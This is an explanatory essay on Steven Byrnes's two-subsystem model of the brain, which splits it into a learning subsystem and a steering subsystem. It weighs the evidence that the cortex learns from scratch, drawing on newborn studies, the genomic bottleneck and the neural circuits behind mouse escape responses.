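# The two-subsystem model of the brain as a blueprint for general AI

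## What the two-subsystem model says and where it came from

The two-subsystem model is a theory of how the brain divides its work between learning and instinct. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, gave it its present form in a series of online posts in 2022, which he revised in January 2026. He splits the brain into a large learning subsystem, which starts out useless and learns its skills from experience, and a small steering subsystem, which the genome builds for particular jobs and which sets the goals for that learning. Byrnes studies the brain because he thinks engineers may someday use similar principles to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities. He wants to know what such a system would be trying to do.

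Squirrels and humans have a cortex with much the same structure, though the human one is far larger. Yet squirrels grow up to bury nuts, and humans grow up to care what other humans think of them. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to the signals that train the cortex. In his account, which he admits is oversimplified, the human brainstem sends a reward for gaining social status and the squirrel brainstem for burying nuts in the autumn. The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone draws the same comparison in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. There is a close parallel in machine learning, where one learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward signal and the data it receives.

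### The parts of the brain and the vocabulary of reward

Seven parts of the brain come up throughout the discussion.

- The cortex is the outer sheet of the brain, and perception, language, planning and voluntary movement all depend on it. In mammals most of it is neocortex, which has six layers.
- The hippocampus, a curled strip along the inner edge of the cortex, stores and recalls memories of events and places.
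- The striatum, a large mass of cells beneath the cortex, helps to select actions and form habits.
- The amygdala, a small cluster deep in each temporal lobe, plays a part in fear and other emotional reactions.
- The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, is best known for making movement smooth and well timed.
- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and reproduction.
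- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing, arousal, swallowing and many reflexes.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. The reward function is the rule that computes the score. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) illustrate it with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its reward function checks for checkmate and gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero developed its entire strategy, which is better than any human's, from that one short rule. An animal's reward function has many components, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good. Biologists call these components innate drives or primary rewards.

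A reward that comes only at the end of a game does little to help a learner choose its twelfth move. The learner therefore also needs a value function, or critic, which is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come. An experienced squirrel's critic rates an oak tree as promising before the squirrel has found any acorns there. Another learned part, the actor, chooses what to do. When events turn out better or worse than the critic estimated, the difference (the reward prediction error) adjusts both the critic and the actor.

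Some learners also learn a world model, which predicts the results of actions, so they can try out a plan before carrying it out. Engineers call this combination model-based reinforcement learning. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the human brain as running a variation on it that nobody has yet invented.

### Three claims

Byrnes's model contains three claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the others.

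Byrnes (2022), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, claims that most of the brain learns from scratch. He includes the whole cortex, along with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, the striatum, defined broadly enough to include the rest of the amygdala, and the cerebellum. On his account, the output of these areas early in life helps the animal no more than random output would. The genome supplies the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring, and these areas learn the rest from experience.

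He also claims that a small remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It has to work from birth, and parts of it act without input from the cortex. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another brainstem circuit for running away.

The boldest claim is that all motivation traces back to this remainder. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint version of the series, Byrnes (2025) explicitly includes "higher" desires such as compassion and justice, which he says come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. A wish to get out of debt is an indirect case. Nobody has an innate drive to pay off a credit card, but the wish grows out of innate drives combined with years of learned knowledge about money, other people and the future.

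In support, Byrnes offers a thought experiment about MuZero, an AI program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would keep producing random moves forever, and no concern for justice would emerge from its planning. He also points to rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that coordinate parenting and sociability, as well as others for aggression. His third argument is that a cortex that only learns to predict its sensory input learns only what is the case, and according to Hume's law, no set of "is" statements yields an "ought". Byrnes accepts Hume's law but concedes that not everyone does.

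The MuZero case makes it very plausible that a planner needs a reward from somewhere, but it doesn't show where a brain computes that reward. The rodent findings are evidence about location, but showing that the hypothalamus drives some social behavior doesn't rule out that other parts of the brain do too.

Curiosity is an awkward case because an animal that enjoys reducing the prediction errors in its own cortex might seem to get some of its motivation from the cortex. Byrnes replies that signals from the cortex and its neighbors do feed into the calculation of reward, and that labeling a given connection between the two subsystems "cortical" or "brainstem" circuitry is a little arbitrary. In the examples he has seen, the brainstem label made more sense. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim about where all motivation begins depend partly on where one draws the boundary.

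### How much of the brain is on each side

Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and the steering subsystem less than 10%. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80%, and the cerebellum about another 10%. His original estimate for the learning subsystem, in 2022, was 96%. He lowered it in July 2024, when he stopped counting the pallidum and the thalamus as part of that subsystem. The pallidum lies next to the striatum and receives much of its output, and the thalamus relays signals to and from the cortex.

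Byrnes also compares species by the share of the brain that belongs to the telencephalon, which consists of the cortex, striatum and pallidum. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He infers that recognizably intelligent and flexible behavior requires a massive learning subsystem, though he regards the steering subsystem as essential too.

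Parrots are the most informative entry in that list because they are only distantly related to apes, yet come close to the chimpanzee's proportion. But the telencephalon is only an approximate measure of the learning subsystem. It includes the pallidum, which Byrnes no longer counts as learning tissue, and leaves out the cerebellum, which he does count. We would expect a large cortex if intelligence depends on learned content, but its size cannot show whether it started out without any useful content, which is the more basic issue.

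Marblestone, Chen and Macosko draw the boundary in nearly the same place as Byrnes. They all put the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum on the learning side, and the hypothalamus and brainstem on the steering side. They differ on a few structures in between.

| Structure | Byrnes | Marblestone | Chen and Macosko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Learning: part of it belongs to the cortex and part to the striatum | Absent from his list of main parts | No placement by name, but the cortical subplate counts as a learning center |
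| Pallidum | Some parts steer; others could go either way | Contributes to steering | Steering |
| Thalamus | Not wholly learning from scratch, though it helps to run the cortex's algorithm | Absent from his list of main parts | No placement in either subsystem |

The cortical subplate in the last column is a group of cell clusters under the cortex. In mouse atlases it includes part of the amygdala, so Chen and Macosko seem to lean the same way as Byrnes there. Each of these disagreements concerns only a small part of the brain. But the broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three versions are not independent. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for helpful conversations. Marblestone presents his account as an exposition of Byrnes's.

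### From the triune brain to a division by computation

The division will remind many readers of the "lizard brain", an idea from Paul MacLean, the American physician and neuroscientist who proposed the triune brain in the 1960s. MacLean thought that the forebrain had evolved in three layers. In his account, a reptilian complex, centered on the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the striatum), controlled primal instincts. A limbic system around it handled emotion, and the neocortex came last and brought rational thought. The astronomer Carl Sagan helped popularize the scheme.

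Neuroscientists have since rejected it, mainly because the evolutionary story is wrong. The earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, including a pallium, the tissue that later separated into neocortex, hippocampus and part of the amygdala in the mammalian line. MacLean's groupings also don't match how the parts function or how they develop in the embryo.

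Byrnes agrees that the triune brain model is wrong and admits that his own resembles it. He replies, as do Chen and Macosko, that the two subsystems are distinguished by the kind of computation they do, not by which evolved first. Both are ancient, since the ancestor of all vertebrates had a pallium for learning and a hypothalamus for steering. Even fruit flies have a learning center, the mushroom body, and Byrnes notes that a fly's smell signals go both there and to a separate region for innate responses, the lateral horn. MacLean's reptilian complex also includes the striatum, which Byrnes counts as learning tissue, and Byrnes's scheme has no separate emotional layer. The division doesn't separate base motives from noble ones either, since Chen and Macosko place compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives, alongside hunger.

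This answers the evolutionary objection, because the model does not depend on which set of structures evolved first. It also removes any support that order might have provided, so the case for the model must now rest on evidence that the two sets of structures compute in different ways.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain theory, proposes a similar two-part model but keeps the evolutionary labels "old brain" and "new brain". Byrnes credits Hawkins's writings with pushing him toward the idea but disagrees with Hawkins about motivation. As Byrnes reads him, Hawkins tends to locate the wish to unravel the secrets of the universe in the neocortex and hunger and lust in the old brain, whereas Byrnes traces all of them to the steering subsystem. Byrnes has switched from "neocortex" to "isocortex", partly to sound less like MacLean and Hawkins.

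Another source of the model is machine learning. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain optimizes cost functions. A cost function measures how badly a system is doing, and training tries to minimize it. They proposed that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that the optimization takes place inside an architecture that already has a good deal of structure. They argued for many cost functions because a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, may not learn the things an animal needs in the order it needs them. A duckling, for example, imprints on its parent and then uses that learned template to set itself goals that help it develop other skills, such as foraging. They also suggested that a brain area for recognizing faces might begin with a crude cue, two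 dots above a line, and later refine its judgment using error signals from areas that process social reward.

The 2016 proposal doesn't assign the evolved part to a single place in the brain. Under that proposal, a brain area could generate its own cost function or receive one from elsewhere, and both genes and learning could shape it. Toward the end of the paper, Marblestone and colleagues ask whether evolution separated cost functions from optimization algorithms, and Byrnes's anatomy strongly implies that it did.

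The year after, George Ellis and Mark Solms published *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, which divided the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains. Byrnes thinks their boundary is close to his, probably closer than any other he has seen in the literature. He added the book to his series in 2024, after a commenter on Twitter suggested it. This suggests that he developed his model independently, which makes the agreement slightly better evidence for the division than agreement among people who had been talking to each other.

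Byrnes has moved the boundary between the two subsystems several times. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes (2020) separated the neocortex from the "subcortex", meaning everything beneath it, which supplied the training signals. He already preferred to count the cerebellum as a learning structure. In a note added a year later, he put the hypothalamus and brainstem on one side and almost all the rest of the brain on the other. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (Byrnes, 2021) explained the change by treating the entire telencephalon as one architecture of repeating loops, with different dopamine signals training different loops. The 2022 series introduced the present picture, and the 2024 revision removed the pallidum and thalamus from the learning side. The January 2026 revision kept the anatomy the same and expanded the arguments about motivation. Most of these changes are probably ordinary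 refinement, but they also show that the same basic idea is compatible with several ways of dividing the brain.

In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone connects Byrnes's work to his own 2016 proposal. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which training signals a learner should get, and he expects neuroscience to have surprises left on that point. Evolution could not simply reward survival or reproduction, because those signals would come far too late for the animal to learn from them. The steering subsystem instead rewards intermediate goals such as food and warmth, as well as play and exploration, which help the animal only later in life. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks a proper test would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

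## What it means for a brain area to learn from scratch

A brain area learns from scratch if its output at first helps the animal no more than chance would, and improves only through a learning algorithm. A newborn's cortex can be full of electrical activity and still meet this definition, as long as the activity does nothing to help the newborn feed, move or stay safe.

Byrnes illustrates learning from scratch with two examples, a deep neural network and the hippocampus. A deep neural network begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections, so it gives random answers until training changes them. The hippocampus lets an animal recall memories, which is very helpful, but only once the animal has something to remember. Byrnes thinks the whole learning subsystem is a kind of memory in this broad sense. It has to acquire what it stores, which can be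 far more complicated than a list of events.

"Useless at birth" is only shorthand, since learning can begin in the womb, where a fetus hears sounds, moves and senses its own body. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a skill seen on a baby's first day doesn't refute it.

### Blank slates, nurture and plasticity

A brain area can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. Besides the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring, the genome can specify how the area turns inputs into outputs, how fast it learns and at what age it learns best. These specifications can be complex. Byrnes would still say that the cortex learns from scratch if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. Convolutional networks, a type of image-recognition program, also have a lot built in. Their wiring makes them check for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which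 is a strong assumption about images and greatly speeds up learning. But they still can't tell a cat from a truck until training adjusts their initially random weights.

The hypothesis doesn't favor nurture over nature. Byrnes imagines a bird born able to recognize a good song but not knowing how to produce one. It sings, compares the result with its innate standard, adjusts, and eventually sings like the rest of its species. Most people would call that song innate, even though the part of the brain that produces it started out useless.

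Plasticity is a much broader notion than learning from scratch. A part of the brain is plastic if particular conditions cause a lasting change in it, and nearly every algorithm stores values that change. A video game keeps track of the player's health without learning anything. Byrnes's biological example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. The circuit works like a counter, and it's hard to say what a larger version of it would be. A learning algorithm of the kind he means may adjust thousands or millions of values, and it usually works better when it has more of them. Byrnes accepts that there is a gray area in principle, but says every real example he has looked at either clearly was such an algorithm or clearly wasn't.

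His confidence that these areas learn from scratch comes mostly from years of using that hypothesis to explain facts about neuroscience and psychology, and repeatedly finding explanations he likes. Other people can't easily check this, so his more specific arguments matter more.

### The argument from a uniform cortex

One of these arguments starts from the fact that the cortex looks much the same all over. Its steps are as follows.

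1. The circuitry is similar across the cortex, so every part of it probably runs a similar algorithm.
2. Adult cortical areas nevertheless do very different things, including vision, hearing, movement, language and planning.
3. As with chess and Go, a single learning algorithm can end up with very different skills. Engineers have trained the same type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots.
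4. Without learning from scratch, it is hard to see how similar algorithms could come to do such different jobs.

Byrnes concludes that the cortex learns from scratch. He argues more loosely that the striatum and cerebellum do too. One type of cell, the medium spiny neuron, seems to appear throughout the striatum. He says researchers have discussed the idea for the cerebellum but haven't reached a consensus.

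The similarity has limits. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and most have six, and areas differ in thickness and in the shapes of their cells. Byrnes points out that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. He would expect this if evolution had changed the settings of one algorithm, but not if the two kinds ran unrelated algorithms, since a halfway mixture would hardly work. Jan, a commenter on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, added that cortical regions develop differently, and doubted that anyone except perhaps Jeff Hawkins believes in literal uniformity. Byrnes replied that even Hawkins allows for variation, and that he himself counts such differences as differences in settings or wiring. That is a reasonable way to describe many of them, but it makes the claim of uniformity hard to refute, because one could describe almost any difference that way.

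The uniformity of the cortex is decent evidence that it learns most of what it can do, but doesn't show that it learns from scratch, which would require its early output to be useless. Two networks can have the same design and learning rule but start with different weights, each already good for something. A uniform cortex could likewise start with a little useful content in each area.

### The argument from random mixing

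In several parts of the brain, signals pass through a very large layer of small cells before reaching the cells that learn from them. There are many more small cells than inputs, and each one combines a few inputs more or less at random. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation because two situations with very similar inputs tend to activate different sets of these small cells.

Suppose an animal should approach when it detects exactly one of two smells, a rule called exclusive-or. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding smell is present and 0 when it is absent. A single output cell fires if the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. With no smell the sum is 0 and the cell must stay silent, so θ is at least 0. Each smell alone must make it fire, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the cell also fires when both smells are present, and no amount of training can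 make it follow the rule.

Now put four mixing cells in between. Each one adds or subtracts each input at random and has a random threshold. Suppose that chance produces these four:

- A fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5
- B fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5
- C fires if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5
- D fires if −x₁ − x₂ > −0.5

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | C | D | Should approach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
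| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The output cell now receives A, B, C and D in place of the smells. Its four weights start at zero, and it fires when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. After each mistake, the weight of every mixing cell that was active goes up by 1 if the output cell should have fired, and down by 1 if it shouldn't have. Going down the table repeatedly, the output cell makes three mistakes in the first two passes and none after that. Its weights end up at +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C and D. It learned the task with one trainable layer, while the mixing cells stayed fixed.

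Suppose we copy the finished weights into a second animal, whose first mixing cell happens to behave like C and whose second behaves like A. Its output cell computes C − A, which is never above zero, so this animal never approaches anything. The weights only suited the first animal's random wiring, so the genome can't supply them in advance, and each animal has to learn its own. Byrnes's point about pattern separation is that whatever reads the output of random mixing has to learn from scratch, even if evolution would strongly favor a head start.

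The clearest evidence for random wiring comes from the fly's mushroom body. According to the Simons Foundation's *When Less is More* (2017), each of its Kenyon cells, which do the mixing, receives input from about six cells, and the neuroscientist Larry Abbott and his collaborators had shown that these connections are random. Byrnes adds that genetically identical flies have different Kenyon-cell wiring, although some inputs are more likely to mix than others. The cerebellum has a similar layout. Its mixing cells, the granule cells, number about 50 billion in an adult human, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Byrnes isn't sure whether anyone has shown directly that the wiring is random in vertebrates, but he argues that the genome could hardly specify the exact connections of 50 billion cells. He also thinks brains have a good reason to use this layout, because training one layer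 of real neurons is easy, while sending error signals back through several layers, as deep learning does, is difficult at best.

This makes learning from scratch very plausible for the mushroom body and fairly plausible for the cerebellum. Growing evidence suggests that experience also changes the mixing layer, but that only adds more learning. A more important limit is that random wiring rules out innate use of particular mixing cells but not of the layer as a whole. For example, an output cell that gave every mixing cell the same weight could signal roughly how strong a smell was without learning.

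The argument from random mixing is weakest for the cortex, where it matters most to the model, and on balance it adds little to the case that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes suggests that granule cells in layer 4, an important input layer in many cortical areas, do the same kind of random mixing. Jan conceded the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex. Sensory areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, so neighboring cells in layer 4 already respond to similar things. Mixing them at random would lose little of that order, and evolution could have built on it. Jan also said that the connections from layer 4 to the layers above it aren't random, though he allowed that they might start out random and become orderly through learning.

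### What newborns can do

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does must come from the steering subsystem, unless the baby learned it in the womb. Byrnes quotes the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that structures below the cortex seemed to control most of what newborns perceive and do. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) go further in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, arguing that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond. They disagree with a common assumption among psychologists, who judge what babies understand by where they look or what they reach for, that the cortex produces those movements in newborns.

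Two groups of researchers published disagreements with Blumberg and Adolph. One proposed that the cortex influences eye movements weakly from the start and gradually gains influence. The other suggested that a cortical system works alongside the lower one and increasingly adjusts it. In their reply, *Infant action and cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph wrote that the dispute also bears on "core knowledge", the idea that infants and adults share the same basic understanding of things like number and morality. A weak early influence from the cortex would refute Byrnes only if it helped the baby before any learning had taken place.

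A cortex that can't move anything might still contain useful innate circuits whose connections to the muscles haven't matured yet. Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2023) describe how the primary motor cortex forms a map of sensations from the body early in its long development. So a cortical area can become quite organized before it controls any movement, and we can't tell from the lack of movement whether learning or the genome organized it.

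Experiments on newborns are also easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. The rival explanation is that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, Byrnes notes, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn.

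Faces are a harder case for him, because newborns can pick them out within minutes of birth. Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, recorded electrical activity from newborns' scalps while simple facelike patterns slowly appeared and disappeared. Brain activity that follows the pattern shows up as a peak at the same rhythm, and this peak was clearly higher for upright patterns than for upside-down ones. The researchers estimated that the difference came from a network, mostly in the right half of the cortex, that partly overlapped with the one adults use for faces.

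This is the most direct evidence here against the hypothesis that the cortex knows nothing at birth, but it doesn't refute it. The recording shows that the cortex responds differently to the two patterns, but not that this response helps the baby look at faces, which lower structures may do instead. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress*, a review, describes a fast route for recognizing faces through the superior colliculus (a visual center in the brainstem) and the amygdala, alongside slower areas in the cortex. The cortex could have picked up the difference from that route. For slightly older babies, *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results as mixed, especially when the pictures change quickly.

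Some of the early organization is probably innate wiring. Kamps, Hendrix and colleagues found in *Connectivity at the origins of domain specificity in the cortical face and place networks* that, in newborns, the regions that later specialize in faces already have linked activity, as do those that later specialize in scenes. The future face regions had stronger links to the part of the visual cortex that handles the center of gaze, and the future scene regions to the part that handles peripheral vision. An innate layout can give each region a suitable stream of data without building in knowledge of what a face looks like. Byrnes's definition allows for innate wiring on this scale.

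### Structure before the eyes open

Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Jan pointed out that these cells already have preferred angles in animals that have never seen anything because researchers sewed their eyelids shut. These animals also have the orderly map of the retina and the separation of signals from the two eyes. He said they can already get around fairly well when their eyes open.

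Byrnes asked whether this is still true without retinal waves, the bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes work. He thinks they may act as fake sensory data for the cortex to learn from. Jan answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. He also mentioned a strain of mice whose retinal waves are less coordinated in space and time. These mice fail to follow moving stripes with their eyes, and their visual cells respond abnormally.

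The reply preserves the hypothesis but makes it harder to distinguish from the opposing view. If the cortex learns about edges from retinal waves, it does learn, and it may well have started from nothing. But the animal's own developing retina produces the waves, so evolution has in effect supplied the training data as well as the learning rule. The cortex can then have useful, species-typical content by the time the eyes open, which is much of what Byrnes's opponents claimed. The two views are also difficult to separate by experiment. An innate circuit might need spontaneous activity just to mature properly, so abnormal development without the waves wouldn't prove that the cortex was learning from them.

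Jan's more basic question was when a brain counts as initialized. A programmer sets a network's starting weights before training it, but a brain has no clear moment between initialization and learning. It forms connections, prunes them and adjusts their strength at the same time, and its activity affects all three processes from early on. Jan suggested some possible starting points, including the formation of the first synapses, birth and, jokingly, graduation from college.

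Byrnes asked in reply whether code that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, could look like a learning algorithm that starts from random weights. Jan agreed that it could, but objected that if any innate rule for changing connections counts as a learning algorithm, the rule could begin with "set all the weights to the values of an adult brain". The area would then technically start out useless and learn everything in one step. To rule this out, we'd have to add that an area's useful content must come mainly from the data it receives. That makes learning from scratch a matter of degree, and retinal waves fall somewhere in the middle.

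### Evolutionary pretraining and the size of the genome

Jan also asked why evolution would leave the cortex without content if it could do better. Animals with eyes have always had edges to see, so a cortex that could detect them from the start would save every animal some time. For this reason, some researchers talk about "evolutionary pretraining". In machine learning, engineers often train a network on one task and then use the resulting weights as the starting point for another. On this view, evolution did the first round of training, and the cortex is born with useful abilities that experience then refines. Byrnes rejects this view. He also expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains specialized innate modules.

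In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explains why evolution favors innate ability. He compares two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and it can reproduce sooner. Learning is useful when it eventually leads to better performance, for instance when an animal must learn where fruit grows locally. Zador's real examples of innate ability include colts that walk within hours and spiders that are ready to hunt at birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the way its biological parents did.

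Zador then asks how much of this the genome could store. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. Identifying one connection's target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. This is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter encoded wiring and the list left out the strength of each connection. Small brains don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list made the same way takes less than 60,000 bits. Its wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

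Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Byrnes uses it to argue that the granule cells must have random wiring and that the areas receiving their output must learn, while Zador uses it to argue that evolution had to compress innate abilities into rules for wiring up a brain. Both can cite it because the calculation only rules out a genome that lists every connection. A short rule such as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbors" can wire up a grid of any size. The calculation doesn't show whether the rules for the cortex are rich enough to make it useful before it learns.

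The genomic bottleneck counts against the most literal version of pretraining. Engineers usually pass on all or much of a trained network's weights, and Zador notes that the genome can't do anything like that. He suspects that the bottleneck favors general-purpose wiring, and he mentions the similarity between the visual and auditory cortex, which is also where Byrnes's uniformity argument begins. A compressed form of pretraining remains possible. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) treats innate ability as a compression problem, in which a much smaller "genome" has to encode the connections of an artificial network. Such work can show how much ability could get through a bottleneck, but not whether evolution used that capacity on the cortex or on the brainstem.

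Zador and Byrnes may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zador describes the hippocampus as an innate scaffold with learned contents. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but which cell stands for which place depends on where they have been. Byrnes could accept nearly all of that. He objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ sharply in how much they have to learn. This objection applies to many of Zador's examples. The foster-raised deer mice show that the brain holds an innate plan for a burrow, but not that the plan is in the cortex.

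## What the hypothalamus and brainstem do without learning

If Byrnes is right, an innate plan like the deer mouse's plan for its burrow belongs mainly to the steering subsystem. In his model, this subsystem has three kinds of output.

- It produces some reactions directly, without any help from the learning subsystem. This suits anything an animal must do from birth, and anything where a single mistake could kill it.
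- It sends rewards to the learning subsystem.
- It sends other teaching and control signals, such as error signals and settings for particular parts of the learning subsystem. It can also direct the animal's attention. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem draws a newborn's attention to faces and speech, which affects what the cortex gets to learn from.

A teaching signal can be a label instead of a reward. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a simple built-in detector for one object making another move. The model labels whatever caused the movement as a probable hand, and uses those labels to learn what hands look like. If it also has a built-in face detector, it can infer where people are looking, based on the assumption that they tend to look toward hands. This shows that crude innate signals could teach a visual concept,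 but not that babies learn this way.

### Rules that have to be written one by one

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that carry out specific real-world requirements. Tax software has a lot of it, such as a rule for one kind of company, an exception for another and a deadline for a third. A programmer can't derive all these rules from a general principle, so somebody has to write each one into the program.

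Chen and Macosko make the same comparison, using swallowing as an example. A circuit in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, activates dozens of muscles in the head in a precise order. It must account for breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway, and it uses information about what is in the mouth and stomach. These details are of little use for anything except swallowing. Chen and Macosko estimate that the steering subsystem runs hundreds of such behavior patterns. In their account, the cortex finds compact descriptions that are useful in many situations, such as edges, faces and speech sounds.

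A built-in rule works only while the world stays roughly the same. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Steering circuits can change during an animal's life, for instance at puberty, but Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, distinguish this from learning.

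### How a mouse escapes from a dark shape overhead

When a hawk dives at a mouse, the mouse sees a dark shape growing quickly above it. Yilmaz and Meister imitated this in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), using a box with a screen over most of its ceiling and a covered nest in one corner. Each mouse spent ten minutes under a plain gray screen. A black disc then appeared above it and grew in a quarter of a second from 2 to 20 degrees of its field of view, roughly from the width of a thumb to that of a spread hand at arm's length. The disc stayed at full size for another quarter of a second, and the sequence ran 15 times.

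The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the rest froze. Three of them started running less than a quarter of a second after it appeared, before it had finished growing.

Yilmaz and Meister then changed the disc to find out what the mice were reacting to. A disc shown from below caused no escapes. They also tested three discs from above: a white one that grew, a white one that shrank, and one that darkened without growing. No mouse fled from these within a second, although some eventually went to the nest. Mice fled within a second when the disc grew at 35 degrees per second, but they took longer to react at ten times that speed and did not escape rapidly at a tenth of it.

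This resembles business logic, with separate conditions for position, darkness, growth and speed. But the response varies between mice. The laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study. The Harvard mice always ran, while some of the Caltech mice froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspect that differences in housing had affected the animals' internal state. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* describes 58 male mice that had never seen such a disc. Some ran and then froze, while others froze immediately. The study attributes the two responses to different midbrain circuits.

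Yilmaz and Meister's mice were 8 to 12 weeks old, so they'd had plenty of time to learn about seeing in general. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes opened, 11 out of 12 mice didn't escape, although some froze. These young mice also moved slowly the rest of the time, so they may not have been ready to run. The escape is very likely innate even though it isn't present at birth, because an innate circuit can take time to mature and laboratory mice have no chance to learn that hawks are dangerous.

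The pathway from the eye to the escape response is short, and the retina does some of the detection. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a retinal cell type that responds strongly to approaching shapes but not to similar kinds of motion. The retina connects directly to the superior colliculus, which connects to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that starts the escape.

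In 2018, Evans, Stempel and colleagues, in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, worked out how the connection between those two regions turns a visual signal into a decision. They recorded from cells in both regions while mice moved around freely, used light to control the cells, and mapped the connections between them. The connection to the periaqueductal gray turned out to be weak and unreliable, but the mice needed it to escape. Its weakness acts as a threshold:

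1. A small amount of activity in the colliculus usually has no effect on the periaqueductal gray.
2. When a threat causes more activity, cells in the colliculus excite each other and keep the signal going.
3. With repeated use, the connection to the periaqueductal gray becomes stronger for a short time.
4. If the combined signal is strong enough, cells in the periaqueductal gray start the escape and determine how vigorous it is.

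A talk abstract from NeuroCure, a research cluster in Berlin, adds that a simple model can describe when mice escape by calculating how far the level of threat is from an escape threshold. The threshold allows some flexibility, and the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* notes that animals often don't flee as soon as they detect a predator. In a later study, *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) found that inhibitory cells in the same region also control escape. Earlier experience of threats affects escape too, through a visual area that Fratzl and colleagues studied.

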